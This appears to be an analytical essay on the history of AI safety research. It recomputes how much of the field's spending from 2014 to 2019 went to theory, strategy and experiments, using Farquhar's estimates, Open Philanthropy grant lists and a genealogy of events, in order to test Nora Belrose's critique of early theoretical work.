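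*Superintelligence* is mainly a strategy book, so Belrose was using "theory" more broadly than the technical-only count does. The non-experimental count, which adds strategy to theory, is closest to her meaning, but it may still not match because her list of what people did before 2020 leaves out expert surveys and policy studies. She was also describing how people used their time, which spending measures only roughly.

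### Replies to Belrose

The best reply to Belrose is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which she gave as a leading example of recent progress, came out of the period she was criticizing. In RLHF, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017 and tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. These were toy experiments, but they led to a standard way of training commercial language models.

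Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, made part of this point in the comments, writing that Russell's group at Berkeley had done a lot of the early work on RLHF. He also objected to Belrose citing his review of Russell's book as evidence that assistance games were irrelevant. In his view, assistance games address what an AI system should do, while deep learning is a way of getting it to do that, so researchers can combine them, as he and several colleagues had done in a paper. But he doubted that the theory had contributed much to today's helpful chatbots, and said that in hindsight the research looked less useful. Alex Turner, another researcher Belrose had cited, sent word that he did think, with moderate confidence, that assistance games were mostly irrelevant.

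Another reader blamed the slow progress on how few people worked on the problem. The spending record supports this. Farquhar's figures for 2014 to 2017, including his forecast, total only $20.7m. A tally published in 2026 puts Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety in 2021 alone at $81.7m. Poor results from such a small field are weak evidence that theory was the wrong approach. Belrose could answer that more theorists without a capable model to study would only have produced more poor results.

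A third critic largely accepted Belrose's history, agreeing that the early research had helped less than today's, but gave a different reason. Nobody then knew what kind of system would lead to advanced AI, so researchers had to "wander in the dark". By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, and a pause would not make them forget that. This is a good objection to Belrose's prediction about a pause.

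The critics mostly disputed how useful the theory had been, not how much of it there was. One researcher thought MIRI's admission of failure was partly facetious and said he had learned a lot from blog posts by MIRI's Abram Demski. Another commenter would have traded ten years of pre-2018 research for one year of current progress. Neither opinion is evidence of what share of the field's work was theoretical.

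### A history built from 323 events

The 2026 tally of Open Philanthropy's giving comes from a genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong. Its author recorded 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including publications, grants and the founding of organizations, then sorted them into 18 research directions and grouped those into four families. The share of events in one family, "Foundations and strategy", fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, which the author describes as a move from philosophy to empirical work.

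That family contains agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized agents), macrostrategy, forecasting and value learning, which studies how AI systems could learn what people want. It doesn't correspond to theory, or to theory plus strategy. Some value learning research is experimental, and governance research belongs to a separate family, along with training programs and other support for the field.

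The 67% also rests on just nine events, so six of them must belong to "foundations and strategy". The post describes six that fit:

| Event | Year | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| FHI founded | 2005 | Macrostrategy |
| MIRI turns to AI risk | 2005 | Agent foundations |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute founded | 2011 | Macrostrategy |
| CSER founded | 2013 | Macrostrategy |
| Foundational Research Institute founded | 2013 | Macrostrategy |
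| MIRI turns to mathematical research | 2013 | Agent foundations |

If these are the right six, theory accounts for two of the nine events (22%) and macrostrategy for four (44%). Reading the 67% as theory's share would overstate that share threefold. One more or one fewer event would change any of these shares by several percentage points.

Event counts also don't measure how much work people did. The founding of a small institute counts as much as an influential paper, and all five events before 2013 are foundings. The author warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was researched. Macrostrategy accounts for 10 of the 27 events (37%) from 2013 to 2016, while all strategy work together received only 28% of the money in Farquhar's figures for 2014 to 2016.

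The fall to 6% depends heavily on which family includes governance, so it doesn't mean that strategy nearly disappeared, either. Governance accounts for 26 of the 82 events from 2024 to mid-2026, not counting those about money, though most of the 26 are summits, laws and company commitments rather than research.

The author also compared each direction's grants with the number of preprints that matched its keywords. Agent foundations and governance both had fewer preprints than expected from their funding. Theorists may have published little for the money they received, but the author notes that the term "agent foundations" is newer than the subject, so a search for it will miss many earlier papers.

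### Strategy grants in a technical total

The genealogy puts Open Philanthropy's investment in technical safety at $6.56m for 2016. That figure almost certainly includes strategy grants. riceissa (2017) posted a list of Open Philanthropy's grants on the code-sharing site GitHub, with five under AI risk for that year:

| Recipient | Amount | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Technical |
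| MIRI | $500,000 | Technical |
| George Mason University | $277,435 | Strategy |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Probably governance |
| AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategy |
| **Total** | **$6,563,985** | |

The George Mason amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*. The figure on riceissa's list is $264,525, which would make the total $6.55m. Open Philanthropy added to the grant in July 2017, which probably explains the difference. The genealogy doesn't list the grants behind its $6.56m, but a different set is unlikely to add up to the same amount.

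The George Mason grant went to the economist Robin Hanson, who planned to analyze what would happen if AI developed through the steady accumulation of individual pieces of software and many parties ended up controlling it. His project and AI Impacts' work are both forecasting. Open Philanthropy filed both under the same heading as its technical grants, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a total for that heading will include them. The grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was presumably for policy work.

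Removing all three grants lowers the 2016 figure by 8%, to $6.06m. The genealogy's 2015 figure, $1.19m, has the same problem. It matches the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy (2017) reported contributing to the Future of Life Institute's grant program, which funded some policy projects as well as technical ones.

The 2017 figure of $43.2m probably includes strategy money too. By August of that year, riceissa had listed $1.99m for FHI and $1.54m for the UCLA School of Law under AI risk. But the $30m for OpenAI makes up 69% of the year's total. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes this grant as the start of a partnership with OpenAI, and the genealogy's author warns that it explains most of the jump in 2017.

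Open Philanthropy awarded $6.56m in 2016, much of it for later use. The Berkeley center received $5.56m of that, but Farquhar estimated that it spent only $0.05m that year. Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's 2016 spending is also $6.56m, but the match is a coincidence, and Open Philanthropy did not pay for all of that spending.

Open Philanthropy's awards are also a poor guide to theory's share of the field because they give an unrealistic figure however the Berkeley center is classified. In 2016, the center received 92% of Open Philanthropy's technical money and MIRI received the other 8%. Theory's share is 8% if only MIRI's work counts as theory, but 100% if the center's work on assistance games also makes it a theory group, as Belrose's account suggests.

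### Theory's share of Farquhar's totals

A recount based on Farquhar's spending estimates does not depend on one donor's awards. The next table counts MIRI's spending as theory and all other spending on technical research as experimental. This split is crude, but MIRI was the largest technical group and most of its technical research was mathematical.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
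| MIRI ($m) | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical research ($m) | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy work ($m) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| All AI safety spending ($m) | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| **Technical-only count** | **100%** | **70%** | **39%** | **37%** |
| **Whole-field count** | **54%** | **50%** | **28%** | **23%** |
| **Non-experimental count** | **100%** | **79%** | **51%** | **46%** |

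For 2016, MIRI's $1.84m consists of $1.75m for its main research program and $0.09m from an FLI grant that Farquhar listed separately. The three counts are:

- **Technical-only:** $1.84m ÷ $4.66m = 39%
- **Whole-field:** $1.84m ÷ $6.56m = 28%
- **Non-experimental:** ($1.84m + $1.50m) ÷ $6.56m = 51%

In 2014 and 2015, theory makes up at least half of the total under all three counts, so the field looks heavy on theory with or without strategy. The choice of count matters more from 2016, when theory is a large minority of technical research and about a quarter of all spending. Only the non-experimental count comes close to half.

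Theory's share fell because other technical research grew much faster. MIRI's spending roughly doubled between 2014 and the 2017 forecast, while spending by other technical groups went from nothing to $3.58m.

Belrose was describing the whole period rather than any one year. Over the four years combined, the technical-only share is 48%, the whole-field share is 32% and the non-experimental share is 57%. Later years count for more in these figures because the field was larger, and the figure for the largest year is a forecast. Still, the combined shares fit a description of the period as roughly half theory better than a description of experiments as rare.

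### How much theory there was outside MIRI

Counting only MIRI misses theoretical work at universities. In 2016, academic projects outside the Berkeley center cost $1.17m. If all of them were theoretical, theory received $3.01m of the $4.66m spent on technical research, or 65%. The whole-field count would rise to 46% and the non-experimental count to 69%.

If all the company researchers did experiments, the true figure must be lower than 65%, because some of the academic projects plainly weren't theory. For example, a Georgia Tech project tried to predict when a deep network would be wrong, and one in Melbourne evaluated the security of machine-learning systems.

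Six project titles do suggest mainly formal or conceptual work:

| Project | Institution | 2016 spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment and moral metareasoning | Berkeley | 0.13 |
| Safety constraints in collective decision-making | Padova | 0.10 |
| Verification of AI-based physical systems | Carnegie Mellon | 0.07 |
| Verifying mathematical properties of AI systems | Stanford | 0.04 |
| Self-policing AI agents | Cambridge | 0.02 |
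| Formal verification of reflective reasoning | Cambridge | 0.01 |
| **Total** | | **0.37** |

Adding these to MIRI gives a technical-only share of 47%. This is a more realistic estimate than one that treats all the academic projects alike, although a title is weak evidence of how someone did the research, and verification projects often involve building and testing software.

But not all company researchers were experimenters. Farquhar's notes show he based DeepMind's figure on "LO", presumably Laurent Orseau, and three new hires. Orseau co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a mathematical paper. Counting him as a theorist, at Farquhar's standard cost of $300,000, would raise the MIRI-only share from 39% to 46% and the 65% share to 71%.

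MIRI's budget also paid for other things. If a fifth of it went to strategy, as may have happened in 2014, the technical-only share for 2016 falls to 34%. Theory therefore probably received between a third and a half of technical spending that year, although a generous definition of theory could put its share well above half.

### MIRI compared with deep reinforcement learning

Farquhar labeled some technical spending "deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning), which covers DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the Berkeley center. This label is the closest his figures come to a category for experiments.

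| Spending ($m) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Deep RL | 0 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| MIRI's spending per $1 on deep RL | – | $2.36 | $1.12 | $0.80 |

MIRI spent more than twice as much as the deep RL groups in 2015 and slightly more in 2016. Farquhar expected the deep RL groups to overtake MIRI in 2017. Including strategy work can't change this comparison, because strategists are in neither group.

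The figures support some of Belrose's description. Farquhar recorded no spending on deep RL in 2014, and her phrase "toy experiments" fairly describes tests on Atari games. "Occasionally" is harder to defend for 2016, when deep RL received about a quarter of the field's money.

MIRI's lead in 2016 may have been larger than the table shows, because the $1.00m figure for DeepMind is probably too high. If DeepMind spent $0.40m, as in 2015, MIRI spent $1.75 for every $1 that went to deep RL.

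However, the deep RL label does not cover all experiments. Whether theory or experiments received more money in 2016 depends on 20 small academic projects outside that label, whose type is uncertain. If all of them were experimental, experiments received $2.82m, about one and a half times what MIRI spent. If all of them were theoretical, theory received $3.01m and experiments $1.65m.

The label also describes subject rather than method. Farquhar based the Google Brain figure on informal conversations, which suggested the equivalent of about half a full-time researcher, including some of Chris Olah's time. Olah is best known for studying how neural networks work internally, not for reinforcement learning. His work was experimental, so the label is wrong in this case but still puts the money on the correct side of the split.

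The Berkeley center, which Farquhar expected to spend $0.50m in 2017, matters more. Moving that money to theory would put theory ahead, with $2.58m against $2.10m for experiments. Belrose would presumably make this change, since she described assistance games as a theory-first effort. Shah's paper applying deep reinforcement learning to assistance games is a reason not to move all of it. The claim that experiments overtook theory in 2017 therefore depends on forecast spending at one new center that did both kinds of work.

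### Theory's share in 2018 and 2019

The three counts can't be calculated for 2018, because there is no usable total for the field. They can be calculated roughly for 2019 using the totals based on 80,000 Hours' estimate, assuming that MIRI spent $3.75m, the same as in 2018.

The results depend on whether the large Open Philanthropy grants to OpenAI and CSET count as AI safety spending. The table spreads both grants over the years they were meant to cover.

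| 2019 | Both grants counted | Neither grant counted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical-only count | 20% | 43% |
| Whole-field count | 11% | 32% |
| Non-experimental count | 54% | 58% |

Leaving out the grants to OpenAI and CSET roughly doubles the technical-only share but barely changes the non-experimental share. The OpenAI grant lowers the non-experimental share because it adds $10m to the field's total but nothing to theory or strategy. The CSET grant raises it by adding $11m to both strategy and the total, so the two effects largely cancel out.

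That count is stable, but that doesn't make it more accurate. The totals mostly leave out companies' own experimental safety research. Adding $5m for it would lower the technical-only share to 16% if both grants are counted and 27% if neither is.

MIRI's spending is also a less reliable proxy for spending on theory in these years, because it included software development, which isn't pure mathematics, though it isn't necessarily experimental research. In a comment on Belrose's essay, one researcher described an undisclosed MIRI research program that used the programming language Haskell. MIRI later wound down part of that program.

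Comparing spending on theory with spending on experiments requires an estimate of what companies spent on safety researchers in 2018 and 2019, and nobody seems to have made one. Spending can't be inferred from the publication of a few influential experiments, because one paper might represent several years of work by a large team and another a few months by two people.

### Whether strategy work belongs with theory

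There is a reasonable case for counting strategy as theory when discussing Belrose's criticism. Her main concern was the lack of a feedback loop, in which researchers try an idea on a system, see how it behaves, and correct the idea. Proofs about idealized agents and philosophical arguments about superintelligence both lack this feedback. If either rests on a wrong assumption about future AI, it can stay wrong for years without anyone noticing.

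Strategy and technical research overlap in *Superintelligence*. The book is mostly about what might happen and what people should do, but it also discusses how an AI system could learn human values. Belrose acknowledged this in the comments, saying that Bostrom had imagined something like Russell's assistance games rather than language models trained on human text. Her objection applied to the book's technical ideas as much as to its predictions, so excluding the book from her criticism because its author was a strategist would be artificial.

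Some forecasting also has more in common with theory than with experiment. Hanson, for example, proposed to reason through one possible future in detail and perhaps write a book about it. Such work can draw on economic evidence, but its conclusions would be hard to check before that future arrived.

But other strategy work collects evidence, as the surveys of machine-learning researchers and of the American public did. A study of past export controls can be wrong about what governments did, and other historians can correct it. These methods are empirical even though they don't involve training a model.

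A lack of capable models held back some technical research much more than it held back governance research. A model like GPT-3 would have been useful to someone testing a way to align language models, but it would have added little to a historical study of export controls. One reader of Belrose's essay drew a similar distinction, arguing that a pause could give people time to work out standards and regulations even if technical research slowed down.

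Forecasting is a partial exception. Better models give forecasters new evidence about how fast AI is improving, and the 2016 survey respondents might have given different dates after seeing GPT-3. But the survey still measured what they believed at the time.

The most defensible choice is to count macrostrategy with theory but leave out surveys and policy studies. Farquhar's figures allow a rough version of this, because he described FHI's budget apart from SAIRC as macrostrategy. Adding only that budget to MIRI's, and dividing by all AI safety spending, gives these shares:

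| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI ($m) | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| FHI, apart from SAIRC ($m) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| All AI safety spending ($m) | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| **Share of all spending** | **100%** | **75%** | **39%** | **37%** |

The 2017 share is likely too high, since much of FHI's expected growth was in governance research. For 2016, using the same research and budgets but counting only macrostrategy instead of all strategy work lowers the share from 51% to 39%, so it is no longer a majority.
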